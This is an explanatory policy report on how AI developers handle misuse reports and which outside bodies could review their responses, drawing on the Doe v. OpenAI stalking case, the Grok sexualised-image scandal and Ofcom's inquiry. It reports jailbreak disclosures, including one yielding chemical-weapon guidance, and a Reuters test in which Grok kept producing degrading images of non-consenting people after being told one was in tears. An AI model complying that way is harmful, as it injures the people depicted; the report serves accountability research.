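# External review bodies for AI developers' handling of reported misuse

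## What a misuse report is and who might check the response

People who discover that someone is using an AI model to hurt others usually report it to the company that makes the model. The company decides what to do, and generally nobody outside it reviews that decision. If nothing happens after a report, who else can the person who made it turn to?

A developer is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, either directly, as OpenAI does with its chatbot ChatGPT, or through an interface on which other companies build products. Misuse means using the model to do harm, or to break the law or the developer's usage rules. A misuse report is a notice to the developer that misuse is happening. It can come from a victim, a researcher, the developer's own staff or automated detection systems. An outside review body is any public or private body that the developer does not control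 and that can examine how the developer handled a report.

A lawsuit from April 2026, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), involves misuse reports from inside and outside the company. All details here are the plaintiff's account. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a 53-year-old man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company deactivated it. He appealed and lost the same day. A day later OpenAI told him it had made a mistake, apologised and restored his access. On 13 November his ex-girlfriend, whom the suit calls Jane Doe, wrote to two OpenAI addresses. She gave his name and email address, called him her stalker, and said he was using ChatGPT to produce fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and business contacts. She asked for a permanent ban. The next day OpenAI support replied in an email signed with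 only a first name, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promising a careful review. She heard nothing more. The man's messages turned into threats, and in January 2026 police arrested him on felony charges that included bomb threats.

*ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the November reply, unless "the situation" means the man's release from custody, which a criminal court ordered that same day. Somebody with access to OpenAI's inbox and logs could settle the point quickly, but Doe cannot. She has never had access to the man's chats, and worked out what happened from what he sent her and from emails on which he copied her.

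### Misuse reports, flaw reports and incident reports

A flaw report tells the developer that its model can behave badly, whether or not anyone has exploited this. For example, a researcher might report a prompt that gets a chatbot past its safeguards. Users file flaw reports too. In March 2025, one emailed the companion service Character.AI to say that a chatbot had turned abusive and urged them to jump off a bridge. Kentucky's attorney general cites the email in a lawsuit, which The Straits Times covered in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*.

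Misuse reports are harder for outsiders to check than reports of flaws in a model. Anyone with access to the model can try to reproduce a flaw, but nobody outside the company can reproduce a stalker's chat history. A misuse report also accuses a particular user, who has privacy rights and may be innocent, whereas a flaw report need not involve any user. Security researchers have long had bug bounties and coordinating centres for flaws, but these probably only partly suit misuse reports.

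A single message can report both misuse and a problem with the model. Doe's email accused a man of stalking her, which is misuse, and it also warned that ChatGPT's authoritative-sounding documents were feeding his delusions, which is a complaint about the model. If a company sends such an email to only one team, it may address only one of the two problems.

An incident report, by contrast, goes from the company to a public authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defines it in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as a formal notice to a designated authority, usually because a law requires it, once an event meets set criteria. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency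 Services after learning that its most advanced model gave expert help with a chemical attack that killed more than fifty people. If a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The European Union has a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to serious harm to one person's health, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Researchers also define "incident" differently. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, reserve the word for events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses. Doe's case qualifies under either definition, but it falls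 well short of the California statute, which requires harm that is catastrophic or involves stolen model weights or a model that escapes or deceives its developer.

That threshold also limits what a member of the public can do with the authorities' own complaint channels. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal where anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident. Cal OES must review the reports that developers send, but the statute lets it ignore those from the public. In the EU, any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which seems to cover ChatGPT because it applies to systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The complaint has to allege a breach of the AI Act, though, and a user who breaks a stalking law or OpenAI's own rules does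 not obviously put OpenAI in breach of it. The tool also does not accept complaints about the articles that require makers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that those complaints go through a separate channel, which is open only to companies that build products on the model. A third route takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to the developer, which a stalking victim does not have.

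The police can still pursue the stalker, but it is not their job to check whether the company handled the victim's email properly.

### How a response can fail

"Nothing happens" can describe at least five different situations, and a reviewer would have to do something different in each.

A developer may have no channel for reporting misuse, or the person may be unable to find it. Longpre and colleagues report that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, partly because developers often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. The reporting route in OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* is for shared chats, and a stalker's target will often have none to point to. A regulator can check for this failure without a case file, by ordering companies to open a channel and then seeing whether it exists.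 China has required AI services to give users a way to report problems since 2023, as Wei and Heim note, and California now requires developers to publish a means of contact with each new frontier model, though that provision doesn't require them to reply.

A company may also fail to reply at all. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent 20 reports of harmful answers through OpenAI's European web form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, which didn't indicate which report it answered. The reports were about the chatbot's own output, so the test does not show how OpenAI treats a warning about a dangerous user. A company can also act on a report without replying. Still, the lack of a reply is the easiest failure for an outsider to establish, because a copy of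 the report and its date are nearly enough. The remedy is to make the company answer.

An answer can also come too late. Doe wrote on 13 November. By her account, the man left her a disturbing voicemail two days later and another on 31 December that threatened her legs. If a reviewer had given the company two months to finish its own inquiry, a reasonable period for a billing dispute, it would have opened the file only after the second voicemail. When someone is in danger, the reviewer needs to set a much shorter deadline and be willing to act before it has all the facts.

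The fourth failure is harder, because here the company does look into the report and gets it wrong. OpenAI banned the man's account, upheld the ban and reversed it within two days, and at least one of those decisions must have been wrong. Edelson PC argues that the reversal was the error, and points to conversations in the account titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But the screenshot showing those titles dates from about 25 September, four weeks after the reversal, so it does not establish what the OpenAI employee saw in August. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, offers an innocent reading of the second title: the man had a theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of air. The post acknowledges that this is guesswork. To judge whether the company decided wrongly,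 a reviewer has to read the logs and know the developer's rules well enough to apply them. The reviewer must also be open to the possibility that a company has banned a harmless user.

Finally, the company may protect itself. A finding that its model helped a stalker is useful to the people suing it, and a ban can lose it a paying customer. Nothing public shows that such motives influenced Doe's case. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission took the concern seriously enough to tell developers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the company wrote the case file, rereading it will not uncover self-protection, so a reviewer also needs internal messages, employees who are free to talk, and an income that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

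A review body that looks for cover-ups may make developers less candid about their ordinary mistakes, which would make the other four failures harder to find. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because companies that expect fines volunteer less information.

### What only the developer can do

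OpenAI's help page lists the milder responses to misuse. The company can warn the user, block the model's reply, stop a chat from being shared, or ban the account, which it says is for "a very limited set of circumstances". A developer can also change the model or its filters to refuse the same request from everyone, and it can report the misuse to the police.

A ban takes effect immediately but covers only one account, so the person can open another or move to a rival's chatbot. Changing the model takes longer and makes most sense when many users are doing the same thing, as when users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people. Of these measures, only telling the police does much about a person who is dangerous offline, but it also exposes private conversations, sometimes those of people who had no intention of causing harm. The central question in the Tumbler Ridge case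 is when a developer should tell the police. In that case, OpenAI had banned the account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Canada.

An outsider can also call the police, but with much less evidence, and can't take any of the other steps because the developer runs the accounts, holds the logs and controls the model. An outside review body therefore has to work through the developer, by asking it to act, publishing findings, ordering it to act or fining it. The court in Doe's case relied on OpenAI to carry out its orders. On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn told OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, Bloomberg Government reported.

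In the United States, an outside body may also have less legal freedom than the company. OpenAI can cut off a user whenever it likes without raising a free-speech problem, but when a court orders it to do so, the user's First Amendment rights are at issue. The Volokh Conspiracy objects that the man in this case was not a party and was not heard. OpenAI raised a similar point at the hearing, citing a Supreme Court decision against broad bans on access to online platforms. The objection may fail where a court has already found someone dangerous, but it would be stronger against an agency that ordered bans on a complainant's word.

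Most of these means are available only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, as some do, cannot see conversations, ban accounts or recall the copies. It can still build better safeguards into the next version, ask hosting sites to remove altered copies, and pass on to the police whatever the reporter told it. If another company offers the downloaded model as an online service, that company has the accounts and perhaps the logs, so a misuse report is better sent there. If the abuser runs the model on a home computer, no company has accounts or logs to check. A reviewer could still ask whether the developer weighed the risk before releasing the model, but that is a separate question from whether it responded to the report.

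### Three models and three questions

A backstop is an authority that leaves the first response to the company and acts only if that response fails. The International Criminal Court follows a similar principle, called complementarity, under which it may take a case only if no state is genuinely dealing with it. Some regulators of online services have the legal power to step in after a company has failed to deal with a complaint. Some companies have also voluntarily joined oversight boards or shared clearinghouses, which have whatever authority their members agree to give them.

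These models can be compared on three separate questions. The first is when the outside body may step in. This depends on its trigger, the condition that must be met first, such as a missed deadline or a threat to someone's life. The second is who steps in, and whether they know the subject and are independent of the company. The third is what powers they have after stepping in.

A review body can have a good answer to one of these questions and not to the others. Judge Kahn's court had strong powers and used them four days after Doe sued, but it could do nothing until she sued. By then, five months had passed since her email, and the man had already been arrested and ordered released. A complaints office that took up her case in November would have acted promptly, but without a right to see the logs, it would have known little more than she did.

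## How reports reach developers and how often they are answered

Doe wrote to two OpenAI email addresses. Most people who want to warn the company would probably first find its web form, *Report Content*, where anyone can report illegal content or a breach of the usage policies. OpenAI asks for any available links to the content, other helpful information, and the reporter's view on whether the content or activity is illegal. Its products also have reporting buttons, for example on advertisements and on GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and publish in the GPT Store. People can report a shared chat without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*.

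A stalking victim often has no link to give, so she would have to put most of what she knows in the web form's box for additional information.

Other developers take reports by email or through their products. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list a dedicated email address at Anthropic for users' safety reports. xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, also takes reports by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, quote the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The rules exclude "model issues" and direct them to a safety address instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's in-product reporting. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, or file a legal complaint explaining why the content is unlawful in their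 country. Both options concern the model's output, so neither seems to have an obvious place for a warning about another user.

### From acknowledgement to decision

Users who click Google's thumbs-down get no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens next. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. Screenshots showed the model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply, which would still give a later reviewer proof of when the message arrived.

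The company then has to work out which reports matter. OpenAI uses automated systems and a trained team of experts to review reports from people. That description doesn't explain how a report gets to a human reviewer, which is probably the most important thing to know in a case like Doe's. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. For misuse, the crucial detail is which account was involved. Doe supplied a name and an email address, so OpenAI should have been able to find the account.

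OpenAI states in *UK Online Safety Act*, a page for British users, that it aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days, or longer if a report is complex. Doe's report did not come under British law, but on the same timetable OpenAI would have decided by about 27 November, after the first of the man's two voicemails but a month before the second.

In the EU, a report of illegal content can lead OpenAI to remove the content, restrict it or take "other appropriate action", according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The reporter may not find out which. OpenAI tells British users that it will follow up only if it needs to, so in many cases they should expect to hear nothing, whether it has banned someone or done nothing. Some of this silence is reasonable, because telling Doe what it did with the man's account would have disclosed something about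 another customer. But OpenAI could have told her that a person had read her report and when to expect a decision, without revealing anything about him.

The right to appeal also favours the user over the person reporting them. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* offers users an appeal when the company has acted against their content or activity. The man in Doe's case could appeal his ban, but the wording does not cover someone whose report led to no action. OpenAI does tell Australians they can take complaints about abuse straight to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

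### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they manage the risks of their most advanced models. Sidhu and colleagues read the public frameworks of 11 developers to see what they promise to do after releasing a model. Six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems: Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42. Four clearly describe a route for escalation or whistleblowing: Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and the start-up Magic make vaguer commitments on escalation, and the other five don't mention it.

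The first count understates how many developers have reporting channels. Google DeepMind and xAI are among the five developers whose frameworks don't mention them, yet Google has reporting buttons and xAI has an email address for reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the frameworks do not show everything a company does internally. The count of escalation routes could overstate how well reports from outside the company are escalated. At Anthropic and xAI, these routes let employees report anonymously that the company is breaking its own safety commitments. That could help an employee who thinks managers suppressed a warning, but it does not get a victim's email from a support agent to someone who can act on it.

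Developers have good reason to take outside reports seriously because their own monitoring misses some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. These incidents include ordinary service failures, so the share for misuse could be quite different.

### The FLARE-AI survey and form

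Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before building their own, FLARE-AI. Four belong to developers, with two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google. Three belong to organisations that coordinate security work: the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the non-profit MITRE. The others are three public databases of AI failures, Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN, and an OECD reporting framework that some governments use internally.

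Only three of the 12 in the comparison let the reporter stay anonymous. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. These totals overstate the options for reporting misuse, because three of the four developer forms are for security vulnerabilities. A victim would use the fourth, OpenAI's Report Content form, which does not allow anonymity and is the only one of the four with no provision for public disclosure or for coordination with other organisations.

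From the comparison and from consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues identified five design problems:

- **Finding the channel.** Besides struggling to find the right address, researchers were often unsure about anonymity, disclosure and what would happen to a report.
- **Knowing what counts.** Each system accepts different things and sorts them into different categories. Google defines four types of prompt attack, for example, but its bounty programme covers only three.
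- **Asking for the right information.** OpenAI's security form has 7 fields and MITRE's has 53. Long forms put people off, while short ones leave out details the company needs.
- **Passing reports on.** There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.
- **Handling illegal evidence.** With child sexual abuse material, merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 systems, the comparison credits only the AI Incident Database with giving guidance on this.

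FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter is directed to the proper authorities and the report goes no further. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a structured, machine-readable file and suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should have it. The reporter decides which of them receive it. A reporter can also download the file and send it independently, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

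The project described in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026. It could deliver reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to take them. Security researchers had tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but nobody had yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

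A victim of misuse could file a report through FLARE-AI, since incidents that have caused harm are in scope. But sending one report to many recipients makes most sense when many models share a flaw. If Doe had done so, she would have spread an accusation against a named man, along with details of her own life, to organisations that could do nothing about his account. Sending it widely would help more if he had moved to another company's chatbot and she did not know which. FLARE-AI delivers reports but can't make anyone answer them, which is one reason for proposing a coordination centre or clearinghouse with staff who would follow up on reports.

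### Studies that counted the replies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. The policies that addressed AI mostly accepted problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. Copying a model through its interface was in scope 90% of the time, harmful output 45% and jailbreaks 27%. These policies are written for security researchers, so a company without one may still accept complaints about abuse through customer support.

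Other researchers have recorded how companies responded when told about a flaw. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a privacy flaw that its researchers reported to 28 model providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had dealt with it. Other providers declined to, and several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) covers security holes in AI agents that handle email. Its researchers contacted 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the holes, including all four makers of the underlying software frameworks but only 18 of the 63 makers of finished apps. Even the vendors that replied had not fixed the holes when the paper was published.

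The largest developers also vary in how they respond. When Rivasseau reported a jailbreak in spring 2026, OpenAI engaged within days, Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback through its safety address, and Google did not reply (Rivasseau, 2026, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*). In CCDH's test in September 2025, OpenAI answered only one report out of 20, after seven days. The company may have improved in between. It may also respond better to a security researcher with a transcript than to a 13-year-old with a complaint. Rivasseau's one report is too little evidence to tell.

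Two studies come closer to misuse because they reported GPTs that other people had built in breach of OpenAI's rules. For *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 such GPTs on 11 September 2024, in categories such as fraud, malware and illegal activity. OpenAI acknowledged the report, and two weeks later 1,316 of the GPTs (73%) were gone. This was the largest removal the researchers had seen in months of tracking the store, which suggests that the report caused it. Five builders later recreated GPTs that OpenAI had taken down.

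The other team had less success. For *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), it tested 782 GPTs and judged that 459 breached OpenAI's policies. The team emailed its evidence to OpenAI, which replied after five days, expressing interest and asking for a public form to be filled in for each GPT. The team considered that unfeasible. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs it had reported were gone. The team does not give the number it reported, so there is no removal rate to compare with the 73%. Severity may explain part of the difference, since most of the breaches in this study involved romantic companions or help with cheating on coursework.

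In both studies the researchers could see the result by checking whether a GPT was still in the public store, but Doe had no way to look up whether the man still had an account.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied how companies respond publicly after an AI system causes harm. They used the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of these incidents and whose editors began tagging official responses in 2023. As of March 2025, it held 4,743 reports about 962 incidents. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, covering 48 incidents (5%). Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 met the database's own definition, which requires a direct, proactive acknowledgement from the company responsible. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had started posting racist messages within a day of its release. Many of the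 other tagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, and some quoted a company answering a journalist.

In the database, incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when the same organisation had built and run the system, even though responsibility is clearer in those cases. They made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more substantially to harmed organisations than to harmed individuals. These figures come from a small and uneven sample of news stories, mostly in English. They also omit private replies to victims and accounts closed without an announcement, so 5% is a poor estimate of how often companies act.

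### Unpublished grading rules

Even when a developer replies, the reporter may be unable to check its judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the severity of jailbreak reports themselves, often by rules they do not publish. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings without seeing the grading rules. One developer may give its top grade to a finding that another would grade as minor. The agreements also make it hard to get a second opinion. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed, unless the company expressly consents to disclosure.

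The two authors argue that developers have an incentive to give findings low severity grades, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. This is plausible, and Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, has seen developers dispute the severity of its findings. The article shows that under-grading would be easy to hide, but it does not measure how often this happens, because it does not compare a developer's grades with an independent expert's.

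Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one in its model Claude Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company has also published a severity scale for such jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. If they are right, developers can make their grading more open fairly quickly when an authority with real power pressures them.

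Under one proposal, every developer would publish grading rules that an outside expert could apply, and would let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened. Much of this could carry over to misuse reports, where the disputed judgement is whether a user is dangerous enough to ban or to report to the police. But publishing the exact threshold would be riskier there, because an abuser could read it and stay just below it.

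### Silence and missing figures

When a company says nothing about a report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it quietly fixed the problem or avoided looking at it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that many companies already learn from user complaints and bug reports internally, without calling them incidents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, thinks fear of lawsuits keeps them from sharing more. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that fear of lawsuits may also make a developer prefer not to acknowledge a report at all.

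A reply is not much better as evidence, since by Doe's account nothing followed the one she got.

Most of these studies also concern flaws or harmful answers rather than misuse. The exceptions are the two GPT Store studies, in which researchers reported published chatbots in bulk. None of them measured what happens when a victim warns a developer about a particular person.

Developers could provide the missing data from their own records. OpenAI reports on its *Trust & transparency* page that in the first half of 2026 it received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests, and sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These figures don't show how many warnings about misuse came from the public, how many a person read, or how many led to action.

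OpenAI's yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act probably come closest to showing how often a developer answers reports. The act requires OpenAI to describe its content moderation, including what it did in response to user notices and complaints. But those reports cover only the EU, and a warning about someone's private chats may not count as a notice about content. A Canadian bill, C-34, would also require companies to publish figures on flags. Any response rate would depend on what the company counted as a response. For example, if an automated acknowledgement were enough, xAI would count as having responded to Barton-Cooper's report.

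## Two cases: Grok's sexualised images and the Tumbler Ridge account

Developers publish little about the misuse reports they receive, so the best-documented cases are the ones that became scandals. Two such cases date from early 2026. In the first, people in many countries complained that users of xAI's chatbot Grok were turning photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and the company's response fell short. In the second, OpenAI's systems flagged a worrying user and the company banned the account without telling the police, and nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to complain about. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

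### How many images Grok made

xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In late 2025 anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag that account and ask it to change the picture. "Put her in a bikini" was a typical request, and users did not need a jailbreak or any other trick. The edited image then appeared publicly in the same thread. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies to other people's posts.

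xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, and requests to undress people on X grew during December. They took off on 31 December, when xAI's founder Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

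Their New York Times article is one of four attempts to measure how many of the images were sexualised. The others are by CCDH, which had tested OpenAI's web form a few months earlier; AI Forensics; and the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, whose count appears in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Who measured | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
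|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours of posts in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

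The percentages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH's definition covered swimwear as well as underwear and sexual poses. AI Forensics looked only at clothing, and mostly covered the period before the New Year surge. But the three estimates that allow a daily figure are fairly close, at between 160,000 and 270,000 sexualised images a day.

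The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to more than 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and it can be hard to judge the age of someone in an altered picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet the legal definition because CCDH's category includes children in swimwear.

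### What X told people who complained

For *‘Put Her In A Bikini’*, Rizwan (2026) interviewed a woman in India, whom the article calls Nisha. On 2 January she posted about the trend, and someone replied with a Grok image of her in a bikini, made from her profile picture. She reported it through X's own form, and a day later X answered that the image did not break its rules.

She then contacted the man from another account and asked him to delete the image. When he ignored her, she posed as her husband and threatened to go to the police, and he sent more altered pictures. At least three new accounts sent her further versions made privately with Grok. She filed a complaint on the Indian government's cybercrime portal, which forwarded it to her local police station the next day, while the image was still online. The image stayed up for nearly 48 hours in all, until the man removed it himself.

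Other people say X gave them the same answer. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges in a lawsuit that X first told her the sexualised images of her did not violate its policies. North State Journal's *Mother of Musk’s child sues AI company over sexual deepfake images* (2026) reports that xAI's only comment to the Associated Press was "Legacy Media Lies". According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, X also found no breach when the research group AlgorithmWatch reported a post advertising a tool for undressing women in photographs.

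Three complaints are too few to show how often X rejected such reports, and the people X helped had less reason to talk to journalists. The closest thing to a rate comes from CCDH's follow-up check on the sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% were still on X on 15 January, at least a week after Grok had posted them. Users, rather than X, may have deleted some of the rest. Even after a post disappeared, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

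The rejections may have been correct under X's own rules. Siddharth P, who co-founded an Indian non-profit that helps victims of online abuse, told Rizwan that X almost never removes an image of this kind unless it shows extreme nudity or meets the narrowest definition of child abuse material. If that is right, a careful moderator would still have rejected Nisha's complaint, and so would an outside reviewer who only checked whether X had followed its rules. India has an outside appeals body for such decisions, the Grievance Appellate Committee, but Siddharth describes it as slow, English-only and tied to the national identity system.

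In public, the company mostly blamed its users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, and an X spokesperson repeated this to TechSpot. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an admission of "lapses in safeguards", but it came from Grok's account, and a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the company's staff knew or planned to do.

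### The curbs and the Reuters test

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which reduced the number of images considerably. AI Forensics objects that this monetised the feature instead of removing it. On 14 January X also announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Matthews (2026) quotes the small print, which limited the change to "those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The announcement did not mention Grok's separate website and app.

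The curbs made a large difference on X itself. Around half of the images in AI Forensics' sample from the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire, but by 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis, though it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test of the chatbot by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to put the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose. For each request, they invented a story in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

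Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the purpose was to degrade them. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and asked for an even more embarrassing pose. Grok complied, and kept making images after being told that the colleague was in tears.

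The reporters asked X and xAI for comment, waited five days and tried again on 27 and 28 January. Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts (67%), down from 82% in the first round. With so few prompts, the fall could be chance, and neither company would say whether it had changed anything between the rounds. Across both rounds, Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Its other failures to comply included error messages and pictures of somebody else.

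OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, so xAI could probably have blocked them too. The test is weaker evidence that the images were illegal, because the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and the images may have been legal in the United States. The test also shows why a reviewer should not close a case when the company announces a fix.

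### Ofcom's investigation

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. It asked whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, tried to keep illegal images away from users, and taken them down quickly once it knew about them. It also looked into privacy, risks to children and age checks for pornography.

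The investigation concerns X's systems, and Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to remove. A British woman in Nisha's position could therefore have helped prompt the investigation without getting a decision about her own picture. Ofcom advised the public to report harmful content to the platform and referred adults whose intimate images were online to a helpline.

In February Ofcom (2026) explained why it was not investigating xAI as well. The act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. When a user makes an image alone with a chatbot, without a web search, and no other user can see it, the act generally applies only if the image is pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's standalone service, which X's announcement had left out. The UK's data protection regulator,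 whose powers don't depend on that distinction, opened an investigation into both companies the same day.

Ofcom also warned that such cases typically take months. It had sent X legally binding demands for information in the week after opening the investigation, and more followed. X, Meta and TikTok went to court over separate requests for data on content moderation and lost, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*.

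On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped age checks from the investigation but kept monitoring them. The investigation still covers X's duties on illegal content and on reporting and complaints. Ofcom has been examining how easily users can report illegal content and how X made its moderation decisions when they did. This is close to what Nisha would want someone to examine, though Ofcom is looking at X's British users as a whole.

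If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it will send the company a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. By early December 2026, almost 11 months after the investigation opened, Ofcom had announced neither a provisional view nor a final decision.

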